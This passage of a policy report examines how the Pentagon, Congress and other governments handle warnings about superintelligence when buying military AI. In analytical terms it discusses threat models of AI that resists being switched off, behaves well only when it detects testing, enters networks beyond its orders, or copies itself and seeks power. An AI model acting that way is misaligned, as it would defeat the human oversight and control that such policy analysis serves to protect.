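The physicists could settle the question because Teller had proposed a definite mechanism and they understood the relevant physics. No equation exists for the point at which a machine escapes human control, but a buyer can still assume the worst where knowledge runs out, as the physicists did. For an AI agent, this means assuming that it is highly skilled and would try to do harm, then working out what it could reach with its access. If it could reach only a folder of meeting notes, the warnings shouldn't stop the purchase, but if it could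 reach a weapons network, better test scores wouldn't be enough to justify buying it. This analysis is only as reliable as the ministry's knowledge of its own network.

### The Pentagon's answer on nuclear winter

The warning about nuclear winter was harder to check. In December 1983, five scientists argued in the journal Science that smoke and dust from a nuclear war could cause months of near-darkness and freezing temperatures. Congress then ordered Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger to report on what this meant for nuclear policy, including targeting and procurement, which is much the same question that the AI warnings now raise.

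In *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate*, Weinberger (1985) accepted that the basic mechanism was roughly right but had "very little confidence" in near-term predictions of the size of the effect. The five scientists' model had only one dimension, height, so it could not represent the oceans, which would moderate the cooling. A study of 3,500 hypothetical targets outside cities had found less smoke than they had, by a factor of over 30 in July and almost 300 in January. A Defense Science Board task force thought the evidence allowed anything from no lasting effect to months of frost.

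The Department of Defense responded by increasing its spending on nuclear winter research from $400,000 in fiscal 1983 to a planned $2.5 million in 1986, and it paid for a study by the National Academy of Sciences. The academy saw a "clear possibility" of severe effects across much of the northern temperate zone. *Nuclear Winter* (1986), a report by GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, notes that the academy found the theory plausible and stressed its uncertainties.

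However, Weinberger did not change policy. He concluded that deterrence, arms control and the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to shoot down missiles in flight, were "fundamentally sound". He also concluded that the danger of climatic effects made the department's plans to modernise its weapons more urgent. He considered the science too immature for measures aimed specifically at the climate.

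Part of this was reasonable. Preventing nuclear war was the right aim whether or not nuclear winter was real, and the total explosive yield of the US stockpile had already fallen by nearly three quarters in about 20 years. Less powerful weapons and fewer attacks on cities would also mean less smoke. But it is suspicious that so much uncertainty supported the programmes the department already wanted. Weinberger argued that even a limited missile defence might reduce the climatic effects more than any arms cuts the Soviet Union would soon accept, although nobody had shown that such a defence would work.

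A consulting firm hired by the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency found that the warning of nuclear winter might change decisions about evacuating cities. Its study, delivered in the summer of 1985 and described in the Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*, advised that moving people to the countryside would not necessarily improve their long-term chances of survival. An evacuation planner could use that advice without knowing how far temperatures would fall, because evacuees would need food in any severe version of the theory. A 1988 interagency study projected "severe disruption" of food production, processing and distribution, according to the National Security Archive (2022).

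The risk from superintelligence resembles nuclear winter more than atmospheric ignition, since research may not settle the question before governments have to act. A ministry could fund research and admit uncertainty, as Weinberger did, but like the consultants, it should also ask which of its plans would fail if the warning were right. When it buys a system, it could write down in advance what finding would make it cancel or change the contract. For a cyber agent, that finding might be a single attempt during testing to enter a network outside its orders.

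## How the Pentagon and Congress have responded

In the 1980s, Congress required Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger to report on nuclear winter, and in December 2025 it asked the Department of Defense for a similar report on artificial general intelligence (AGI). Before then, AGI had come up mostly in advisory studies, which the department was free to ignore.

### Two early studies

In July 2017, six months after the JASON panel called fears of an existential threat from AI uninformed, Harvard's Belfer Center published a study of AI and national security. Gregory Allen and Taniel Chan wrote it for the director of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. The Washington Times (2017) quoted their view that "speculative but plausible hypotheses" suggest that general AI, and especially superintelligence, could threaten humanity's existence.

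That is a fair description of the warnings, but it includes no probability, and a buyer could do very little with it. The study's three policy goals, as listed by the Belfer Center, were more useful: keeping the US lead in technology, supporting peaceful and commercial use, and reducing catastrophic risk. Allen and Chan drew their lessons from nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biological technology. The newspaper picked out future weapons such as driverless car bombs and swarms of small explosive drones, which would not need superintelligence.

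A department's goals of keeping its lead and avoiding a catastrophe can conflict, since the first is a reason to field a system early and the second may be a reason to wait. Most of the later disputes in Washington have been about which goal matters more.

The National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, published its final report in March 2021. The commissioners worried mainly that the United States would lose a contest with China. They opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, arguing that properly tested weapons can comply with the law of war if a human commander authorises their use. They also wanted the United States to declare that only people may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, which requires no opinion about superintelligence, and to seek the same promise from Russia and China.

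The Future of Life Institute (2020) and two other research groups thought the commission had defined its subject too narrowly. In an October 2020 comment, they complained that biological threats were still outside its main lines of work, although COVID-19 had by then killed more than 200,000 Americans. The same complaint applies to AI accidents, because people asked to study a contest with a rival may easily neglect dangers that no rival is causing.

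### What the autonomous-weapons directive covers

The department's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve such a weapon before formal development begins. Before anyone uses it in operations, the vice chairman and the under secretary for policy must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition.

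Under the 2023 edition, the weapon has to work in realistic conditions against an enemy trying to defeat it. It has to stay within the time and area its commander intended or, if it cannot, stop or request instructions. Operators must be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways, and testers must reexamine it if machine learning changes how it operates.

Commanders must also be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This requirement is weaker than it may sound. A person has to assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, but the weapon can then operate by itself, according to Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, whom Basumallik and colleagues cite.

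The directive therefore covers ordinary loss of control, such as a drone that keeps attacking after its mission is over. It has no test for a machine that resists being switched off, or one that behaves well only because it detects that it is being evaluated. The omission matters little for most weapons in service, because they can't do either.

The directive's scope is a bigger problem. The 2023 edition excludes autonomous cyber capabilities, so a military agent like the ones that broke into Hugging Face would not need this review. Other rules govern cyber operations, but the scientists' warnings apply best to this type of system. The directive also doesn't generally cover Maven or the language models on GenAI.mil, since they are not weapons. It exempts defensive systems like the Phalanx from senior review if a person supervises them. That exemption is easier to justify because the Phalanx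 has been in use for more than four decades.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for an "urgent military need". Congress has not tried to remove this power, but section 1061 of the 2026 defence authorisation act requires the department to tell the defence committees about any waiver within 30 days, including the reason, the weapon concerned and how long the waiver should last. An earlier act requires annual reports until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons that officials approve and deploy.

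### The AI Futures Steering Committee

The same act, the 2026 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), deals directly with AGI. The NDAA is the annual law that sets US defence policy, and the 2026 edition became law on 18 December 2025. In section 1535, Congress told the secretary of defense to establish an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The text is in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025).

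The committee is very senior. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs chair it together. Its members include the second-ranking officers of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard Bureau, the department's chief digital and AI officer, and the under secretaries for acquisition, research, intelligence and finance. Several members can approve or stop a purchase. The under secretary for policy, who must approve autonomous weapons at both stages, is not listed, although the secretary may add other representatives.

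The committee has to:

- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any that exists, including systems that approach or achieve AGI;
- forecast how AI might develop and which technologies, such as agents or new kinds of chip, could lead to AGI;
- assess what US adversaries may do with AI, including whether they are pursuing AGI, and develop defences;
- analyse how advanced AI on the department's networks would affect commanders;
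- write a strategy with safeguards for human decision-making, including people's ability to override an AI system.

The duty on human override comes closest to the scientists' concern. Congress also asked for the policy before the technology exists, whereas JASON had advised the department to treat AGI as a small part of its business. But section 1535 doesn't mention superintelligence or define AGI. When the compromise bill appeared, DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* used IBM's definition, under which AGI can match or exceed people at any task. A committee that adopted a definition this strict could conclude that AGI was far away and that little needed to be done.

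It is not clear whether the committee has ever met. As of 30 June 2026, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign that the department had established it, and no later announcement has been found. The department may still have met its deadline, since Congress did not require it to announce the committee or its meetings.

The committee must meet at least every three months, so even if it started on time, it might meet only three or four times before its report is due on 31 January 2027. The deputy secretary must publish the report's unclassified part. After that report, the committee has no further deadline before the law ends it on 31 December 2027. Congress provided no staff or budget, and Basumallik and colleagues worry that busy members will send subordinates who can draft a report but can't settle disputes between the services.

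A neighbouring provision, section 1533, may affect purchases more. A team from across the department will write a standard method for assessing AI models, including tests, security and ethics, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Congress wants the method by June 2027 and assessments of the department's major AI systems by January 2028.

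A "major" system is one with at least 500 users a year in the department. GenAI.mil easily qualifies. An experimental agent with 30 users in a cyber unit might not, although it could do far more damage than a tool for drafting reports. Systems still in research and testing don't count. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the most powerful systems may have very few users, and they want Congress to ask how the department will assess them. It would make more sense to base the threshold on what a system can access and do than on its number of users.

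### Senator Banks's letter and a proposal for 2027

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to Hegseth about the committee on 3 March 2026, a month before its deadline. In the letter, reproduced in his office's *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026), he requested a staff briefing within 60 days. This encouraged Basumallik and colleagues, because one persistent senator can keep a committee from being forgotten.

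Banks asked whether recursive self-improvement could give the United States or China a permanent lead, and how Americans would notice if China was close to it. He did not ask the scientists' question, which was whether people could still control the result. His other questions covered the gap between the two countries' models, Chinese sabotage and secret data centres.

The questions on Banks's list are sensible ones for a defence committee, and one of them was how Chinese officials see the risks of superintelligence. But if the steering committee followed the list closely, it could produce a good report on China with little on whether the department can control its own systems.

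Another proposal would have created a permanent office for AGI. In June 2026, Representative Harrigan of North Carolina proposed an AGI Preparedness Initiative for the 2027 defence act in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026). The amendment defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human experts across a wide variety of domains, including cyberattack, persuasion and self-improvement.

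The amendment is much more practical than section 1535. It would require the chief digital and AI officer to define several tiers of AGI for purchasing requirements, run wargames on AGI crises, and write plans for responding to them. At least half the technical staff would need graduate-level training in AI or equivalent experience, and staff would spend at least 90 days at a time working in AI companies. Every general and admiral would take a course on AI safety and control and on Chinese capabilities. The tiers could be especially useful, because a contract could require a new safety review whenever a model moved up a tier.

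The amendment would also have officials consider a more aggressive option, in which the department runs its own secret project to build AGI. Secrecy might protect the technology from theft, but the project would carry the risk that Mitre saw in any crash programme, and outside scientists would find it harder to tell whether the work was safe.

The proposal's fate is unclear. Harrigan had to get it through the House Rules Committee and then a vote of the full House, and it would then have to survive negotiations with the Senate.

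### The "AI-first" strategy

By contrast, Hegseth ranked the risk of slowness above the risk of "imperfect alignment" in his January 2026 strategy memo. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes him as saying that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins". He wants an "AI-first" force and ordered that the newest commercial models reach service members within 30 days of public release.

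The memo set up seven leading projects, including GenAI.mil. Another, Agent Network, will develop agents for managing battles and supporting decisions, from planning a campaign to the kill chain (the steps from finding a target to attacking it). Amodei's warning about agents applies most directly to this project. Swarm Forge will test tactics for fighting with and against drone swarms, and Open Arsenal is supposed to turn technical intelligence into weapons in hours instead of years.

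A Barrier Removal Board meets every month and can waive any requirement that slows the delivery of AI, unless the requirement is in a statute. Directive 3000.09 is a department policy, not a statute, but it has its own waiver procedure, and the public accounts do not explain whether the board could bypass it. Either way, Congress should hear about a waiver for an autonomous weapon within 30 days, but it has no similar right to hear about a waiver for an agent that plans strikes without firing weapons.

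In June, Trump signed a memorandum that gave Hegseth and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing so that they can take in the most advanced models quickly, from several suppliers. Basumallik and colleagues could not tell how this would fit with the assessment method that Congress had ordered. The dates suggest that it will fit badly:

| Step | Timing |
|---|---|
| New commercial models reach service members | Within 30 days of release |
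| Steering committee reports on AGI | 31 January 2027 |
| Team completes its method for assessing models | 1 June 2027 |
| Department completes assessments of major systems | 1 January 2028 |

The department's deadline for putting a model into use comes much sooner than its deadline for assessing the model by the new method. A model that a company releases in December 2026 could be in military use for almost a year before that assessment has to happen. The company will have tested the model before then, and officials can test it in other ways.

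### The argument from competition

Hegseth's argument for speed depends on competition with China, and officials made the same argument in September 2026 after Amodei called for a slower pace. Troy Meink, the secretary of the Air Force, called AI a race the United States cannot lose, according to the Hungarian newspaper Népszava, citing Politico. On 23 September, hours before Chinese president Xi Jinping arrived in the United States, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that every technology carries risks but "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". Scott Kupor, who directs the government's personnel office, later told CNBC that slowing down would not stop adversaries from advancing. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported both Stanley's and Kupor's remarks.

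This argument is a strong one. If only American companies slow down, a Chinese company may build the dangerous system a little later, and the United States would then face it with weaker defences. A treaty would be better, but a government can't assume it will get one.

Stanley's phrase does not fit what most of his opponents wanted, though. Amodei had proposed that companies coordinate and governments cooperate, and he opposed a complete halt. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted Trump and Xi to negotiate a joint pause. But on the day Stanley spoke, Sanders introduced a bill that would pause advanced AI development until safeguards are in place. That pause would be unilateral if Congress passed the bill before China agreed to anything.

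Stanley also conflated how fast companies improve their best models with how fast the department adopts them. Amodei had written about improving models, but Stanley's examples were about adoption: up to two million people a week on GenAI.mil, compared with perhaps 80,000 using any AI in the department before, and a pilot programme to speed up contracting. Settling one pace does not settle the other, because the department could adopt existing models quickly while the companies slowed their research, or spend longer testing each model while the companies kept improving them quickly.

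The strength of the argument from competition depends on how much harm a delay would do, so "speed wins" can't be the right rule for every purchase. To take invented figures, suppose a month of extra tests would lower the chance that a network agent disables a base from 5% to 2%, and that such a failure would cost $100 million. The tests would save $3 million on average, so they would be worth doing if a month's delay cost less than that. Delaying a clerical tool might mean a few weeks of slower paperwork, but delaying a defence against a new enemy drone might lead to deaths, and speed could easily be worth the risk.

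Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, accepts much of the competitive argument but thinks it is flawed. In his talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, he distinguished the familiar race with China for economic and military power from a race towards superintelligence, in which people compete "against our own creations". He warned that "conflating these races invites catastrophe".

Beall's reason is that a country gains nothing by being first to build a machine it can't control. A superintelligence that escaped would harm everyone, including the country that built it, whether that was the United States or China. He therefore wants the United States to adopt military AI faster, restrict China's access to American technology and spend as much on alignment research as it did on the Manhattan Project. He also wants a treaty with China on AGI, because he thinks the AGI race can only be "survived". The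 deadline he gave his audience, about 1,000 days, is a guess.

Beall's distinction helps show the limits of the competitive argument. Competition is a good reason to buy a reliable drone defence soon, but a poor reason to connect an unreliable agent to a weapons network, since a rival would gain from the failure without having to do anything. The distinction is less clear for general-purpose models, because the companies that sell them to the department are also trying to build AGI, and military contracts help pay for both.

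The facts behind the argument are also less certain than officials suggest. In March, Banks was still asking the department whether Chinese leaders were aiming for rapidly self-improving AI. If the department doesn't know, it can't be sure that the United States is in a race to AGI as well as an ordinary technological contest. Stanley said American industry is ahead and will stay ahead. If he is right, the department has time for more testing than Hegseth's memo allows.

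Other critics argue that recklessness would itself weaken the United States in the contest. According to the Atlantic Council's *The US is struggling with its adversaries over the future of AI*, a commission of senior figures from government, universities and industry concluded in June 2026 that the country cannot compete effectively if Americans see AI mainly as a threat. The threats it listed ranged from lost jobs to "catastrophic or uncontrolled forms of warfare". In recent polling, 60% of Americans distrusted AI somewhat or fully. Senator Richard Blumenthal argued, in comments Népszava also relayed from Politico, that a runaway AI that hacks into systems is as much a danger to the Pentagon as to anyone else. He thought the Pentagon could be very good at assessing such risks but had so far declined to do so.

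### The dispute with Anthropic

The department's longest dispute over AI safeguards concerns the terms of use set by Anthropic, the company Amodei runs. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The department later wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance within the United States, and refused Hegseth's demand to drop them in February 2026.

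Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a "supply chain risk", a label the government normally reserves for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. He signed the formal decision four days later, on 3 March. It bars the department from buying Claude and its contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

The department argued that it could not depend on a model that might refuse an order. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe, summarises the evidence. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had told the department that a possible operation would violate its terms. Officials feared that people might die if the model stopped cooperating during an operation. They also said that Anthropic could manipulate the software. They dropped the claim that it could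 manipulate the government's version after delivery, but the company trains the model and could in theory send updates.

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, objected more bluntly on CNBC on 20 November, saying that Anthropic's terms rule out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, which is what the department's suppliers do (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). That restriction is much wider than the two exceptions over which the talks broke down. The department can plan around a ban on fully autonomous weapons, but it would be hard to build Agent Network on a model that nobody may use to manage a battle.

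Anthropic replied that the department was punishing it for speaking publicly about AI safety and had given it no fair chance to respond beforehand. It also argued that Congress wrote the law to target hostile foreign actors. According to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, the company says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, a figure no court has confirmed. Anthropic has a commercial interest at stake as well as a principle.

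Hegseth had used two different laws, so the company had to sue in two courts, and the courts disagreed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) compares the decisions.

| | San Francisco district court | Washington, D.C., appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes | No |
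| Did the department retaliate for speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | For Anthropic, in August | For the department, 2–1, on 25 September |

The appeals court decided only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable, and it resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) describes the ruling as a victory for Trump and the Pentagon. The ruling did not establish that Claude had endangered an operation. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law also requires malicious intent.

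Some of the department's conduct weakens its case. It kept using Claude to support operations in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed. In May, Michael called Anthropic's Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding and fixing security holes, "a separate national security moment". The appeals court was not persuaded that such use undermined the decision. By November, Michael said the department was not using Claude for "war activities".

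On 20 October, 17 former national security officials from administrations of both parties, including former director of national intelligence Avril Haines, asked the court to reconsider. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that they argued the department had decided first and found its reasons later. They also warned that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" can get the company excluded.

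This last point is the most relevant to the scientists' warnings. Anthropic's two exceptions covered uses that a government could attempt with today's models, so they had nothing to do with superintelligence. But a company worried about losing control of a future model would want similar limits on its use, such as forbidding agents to run weapons without supervision. After this ruling, its lawyers would have to consider whether it could lose every defence contract by setting such a limit. The department can reasonably reply that elected governments, not companies, should decide how to fight wars, but it could have ended the contract and bought from a competitor without applying the label.

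The department's argument in court is also hard to reconcile with Hegseth's memo. In the memo he accepted imperfect alignment for the sake of speed, but in court his lawyers treated a model that might not follow orders as an intolerable danger. A refusal and an unauthorised attack are different failures, but a buyer who tests for one should also test for the other, because in both cases the officer in charge can't rely on the software to follow orders.

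Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of wide importance. Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The court had not decided by 20 November, and the exclusion remained in force.

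### The renaming order and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", and "AI" with "SI", in official communications where the law allows. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*, the official reason is that the old term no longer reflects what the technology can do.

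The order makes documents harder to interpret, though it does not change what any system can do. An official paper on "super intelligence" may now be about a chatbot, a spare-parts forecast or the kind of machine that Hawking feared. Section 1535 still uses "artificial intelligence" and "artificial general intelligence".

On the day of the order, the heads or senior executives of six companies signed a one-page accord at the White House. They included Amodei, whose company had lost in the appeals court four days earlier. The signatories promised internal checks on their models, audits by an outside firm and reviews by their boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it seems to have no legal force.

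Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, it will coordinate the government's work to keep the United States ahead and lead its dealings with companies, consumers, religious organisations and others. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the force, which reports to Trump and his chief of staff. The announcement did not set a timetable or specify the force's powers, and nothing so far makes it responsible for enforcing the accord. CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) notes that Trump considers outpacing China more important than addressing public concern about AI.

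Kupor, one of the Force's leaders, told CNBC that the government would not "sit around and wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work". He suggested that outside auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the power to check the results and enforce the law. If the Force created such audits, the military could use them because it buys the same models. If an auditor found that a model tends to exceed its permissions, the department would need to know before its 30 days are up.

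Michael, who runs the Pentagon's research and engineering, represents the department among the leaders and has argued publicly for moving fast. His office also gives him a role in approving autonomous weapons before development and a seat on the AI Futures Steering Committee. He is therefore well placed to connect the White House's safety work with the department's purchases, though his programmes are among those that would slow down if an audit went badly.

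## How other governments and international bodies have responded

When Congress created the AI Futures Steering Committee, it asked one group of senior officials to consider both AGI and the AI on the Defense Department's networks. Hardly any other government has done this. Most discuss loss of control and military AI in separate documents.

### The United Kingdom

Britain dealt with the risks of advanced AI and the military use of AI separately, within a month of each other. In November 2023 it hosted a summit on the most advanced AI at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration with the European Union. The signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and of losing control over models that don't follow human intentions, but they did not mention weapons.

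On 1 December a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the UK Parliament, published *Proceed with Caution*, a report on AI in weapon systems. The government had already promised to be "ambitious, safe and responsible" with military AI. According to UK Parliament's *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI*, the committee wanted ministers to put this promise into practice and to win public and democratic support for autonomous weapons. Its chair, Lord Lisvane, told Army Technology that it had also been very clear about the risk of escalation if leaders hand decisions to AI. The committee therefore recommended a ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications.

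*Proceed in Harmony* (2024), by Drone Wars, a group that campaigns against armed drones, calls the committee's conclusions "hardly radical" and notes that the committee's members came from the political and security establishment. Their background makes their call for human control at every stage, from design to deployment, harder to dismiss.

The UK government's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* answered the committee's 36 conclusions and recommendations in February 2024. Ministers offered less on nuclear weapons than the committee wanted. They promised that people would always keep political control of the weapons, however the armed forces used AI in strategic systems. A prime minister could keep that promise and still base a decision on a false warning from an AI system. Critics quoted in Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting responsibly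 on military AI* thought the response merely confirmed a course the government had already chosen.

The UK Ministry of Defence set out its main rules on AI in JSP 936, a directive issued in November 2024. The rules apply throughout the ministry, including to office software and decision-support systems as well as weapons. Each part of the ministry must appoint a senior officer responsible for AI, and project teams must show how they will meet the ministry's ethical principles, which include reliability and human responsibility. JSP 936 is broader than the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. A team that followed it carefully might well notice an AI agent exceeding its permissions.

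A civilian body, the AI Security Institute, is mainly responsible for research on loss of control, and it tests the most advanced commercial models. The government has said the institute will work with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory. That partnership could be more useful to a buyer than another declaration, provided the institute's findings reach the officials who sign contracts.

### China

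China comes closer to treating the two subjects together. In a 2018 paper for the UN weapons talks, it listed five features of the autonomous weapons that concerned it:

- they are lethal;
- they act without human intervention throughout a task;
- nobody can stop them once they have started;
- they kill indiscriminately;
- they learn from their surroundings and extend their abilities beyond what people expect.

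The features about stopping and learning are close to what Hawking and his co-authors feared in a superintelligence. But if a weapon must have all five features to qualify, almost none does. The Phalanx, for example, has an off switch and does not learn. China could then support a ban on such weapons and still develop nearly everything its armed forces want.

China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 also addresses both subjects, calling for AI to remain under human control at all times and for countries to be "prudent and responsible" with its military uses. A Chinese standards committee went further in a 2024 AI safety framework, warning that future AI might copy itself, seek power and try to take control from people. That framework is guidance for developers and civilian users.

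These are statements of principle, and China has been more reluctant to make commitments on military AI. At a 2024 conference in Seoul, about 60 countries endorsed a blueprint for responsible military AI, but China did not. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, says the Chinese military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. That speed is hard to combine with careful human control, a problem the Pentagon also faces.

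### The weapons talks in Geneva

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its protocols already restrict mines and incendiary weapons and prohibit blinding lasers. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that some autonomous weapons don't use AI. The talks may therefore cover a simple sensor-triggered weapon, but they don't cover an AGI that controls no weapon.

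The convention's members held a review conference from 16 to 21 November 2026. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 states wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed. Because the convention works by consensus, a single state can block a decision. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ: Συμφωνία για νέες συζητήσεις περί αυτόνομων όπλων εντός διετίας* (2026) reports that some formal sessions were cancelled because of Russian objections to procedure, and that delegates argued over a few words until after four in the morning on the last night.

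States at a conference in Geneva agreed to write an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons within two years. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, said states will decide only at the end whether the text is binding, non-binding or a mixture of the two, according to Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı*. A group of government experts had already agreed on possible elements of such a text.

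Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the conference's outcome a "significant achievement", although the secretary-general had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. In Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), the Red Cross noted that 163 states had backed negotiations in a General Assembly committee a month earlier. Both reactions are reasonable, because the conference gave diplomats a deadline and a text to write, but the countries that make many of the weapons can still refuse to be bound by the text.

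The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict, as well as those that target people. The ban on unpredictable weapons is the closest the talks come to the scientists' warnings, since unpredictable behaviour is one of the mechanisms that present weapons share with more advanced AI. But the Red Cross is concerned with whether commanders can protect civilians, as the law of war already requires, and even an unintelligent weapon can prevent them from doing so.

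Some observers and former officers now suggest a separate process outside the convention. Governments did this for landmines and cluster munitions, and produced binding treaties that the United States, Russia and China never joined. A ministry that buys autonomous weapons in the meantime can't know what the rules will be in 2028, so it would be sensible to ensure its engineers can switch off any function that attacks people without approval.

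### The gap between civilian and military rules

The European Union's AI Act of 2024, the most detailed law on advanced AI, excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". According to the Act, international law is a better framework for regulating AI in the use of lethal force. The Act also requires companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include loss of control under a voluntary code of practice. The EU therefore deals with loss of control in its civilian law and leaves military AI mostly to national governments. One exception is that the European Defence Fund can't pay to develop lethal autonomous weapons that people cannot meaningfully control when they select and attack targets, unless the systems are purely defensive.

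The UN General Assembly also treats civilian and military AI separately. In March 2024 it adopted a resolution on safe and trustworthy AI that applies only to the "non-military domain". The scientific panel on AI that it created in 2025 is also limited to that domain, so the UN's main source of expert advice on advanced AI can't study how armed forces use it.

In December 2024 the Assembly passed a separate resolution on AI in the military domain, by 159 votes to 2. It asked governments for their views on military uses other than autonomous weapons, and listed arms races, miscalculation and escalation among the dangers. The resolution is the broadest of the texts, but it imposes no new obligations and is not about AGI.

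Suppose the armed forces of an EU country bought the kinds of system described earlier. The coverage would be roughly as follows.

| System | EU AI Act | Geneva weapons talks | General Assembly's military AI resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx-type gun | No | Yes, though a final text may treat defensive weapons leniently | Yes |
| Targeting software like Maven | No | Not if an officer decides on each strike | Yes |
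| Chatbot for military staff | The company's general model, but not a version used only for defence | No | Yes |
| Military cyber agent | No | Probably not | Yes |

Of the systems in the table, the cyber agent is the most worrying, because the scientists' warnings apply best to it and no binding rule made for AI covers it. The ordinary law of war and the country's own military rules still apply.

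### Whether to keep the subjects apart

Diplomats have a good reason for the division, because narrow agreements are easier to reach. China and the United States could both sign the Bletchley declaration partly because it contained no commitments about their armed forces. In Geneva, delegates took a whole night to agree on a few words about weapons they can already describe. If they had also needed to define AGI, a government that wanted no agreement could have used the definition to cause further delay. That delay would not have helped civilians in Ukraine and Sudan, where armed forces already use weapons with some autonomy.

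The two subjects also need different experts. A lawyer who knows when an attack is disproportionate may not know how to judge whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and a machine-learning researcher may never have read a targeting order.

The argument against the division is that it leaves some military uses of general-purpose models outside both sets of rules. A company might test its civilian model for loss of control, as European law requires, and then sell a ministry a version with extra tools and access to secret networks. The new tools could make the model much more dangerous, but the AI Act wouldn't require another assessment, and the Geneva talks wouldn't cover the model unless it became part of a weapon. The division also weakens Aguirre's idea of using weapons treaties as practice for AGI, because the officials who discuss advanced AI aren't the ones learning to negotiate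 about weapons.

The second argument is right about the gap, but it doesn't show that governments should merge the talks. A ministry can close much of the gap by requiring in its contracts that the company repeat its loss-of-control tests on the military version, with the tools and permissions that version will have. This needs no treaty or agreed definition of AGI. But it would not reassure a rival, so governments still have to talk to each other.

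### Contacts between the United States and China

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also said that countries should develop military AI prudently. They could agree on the nuclear commitment because it covers a single decision, but it has no means of verification and leaves out the early-warning and intelligence systems that could mislead the people who make that decision.

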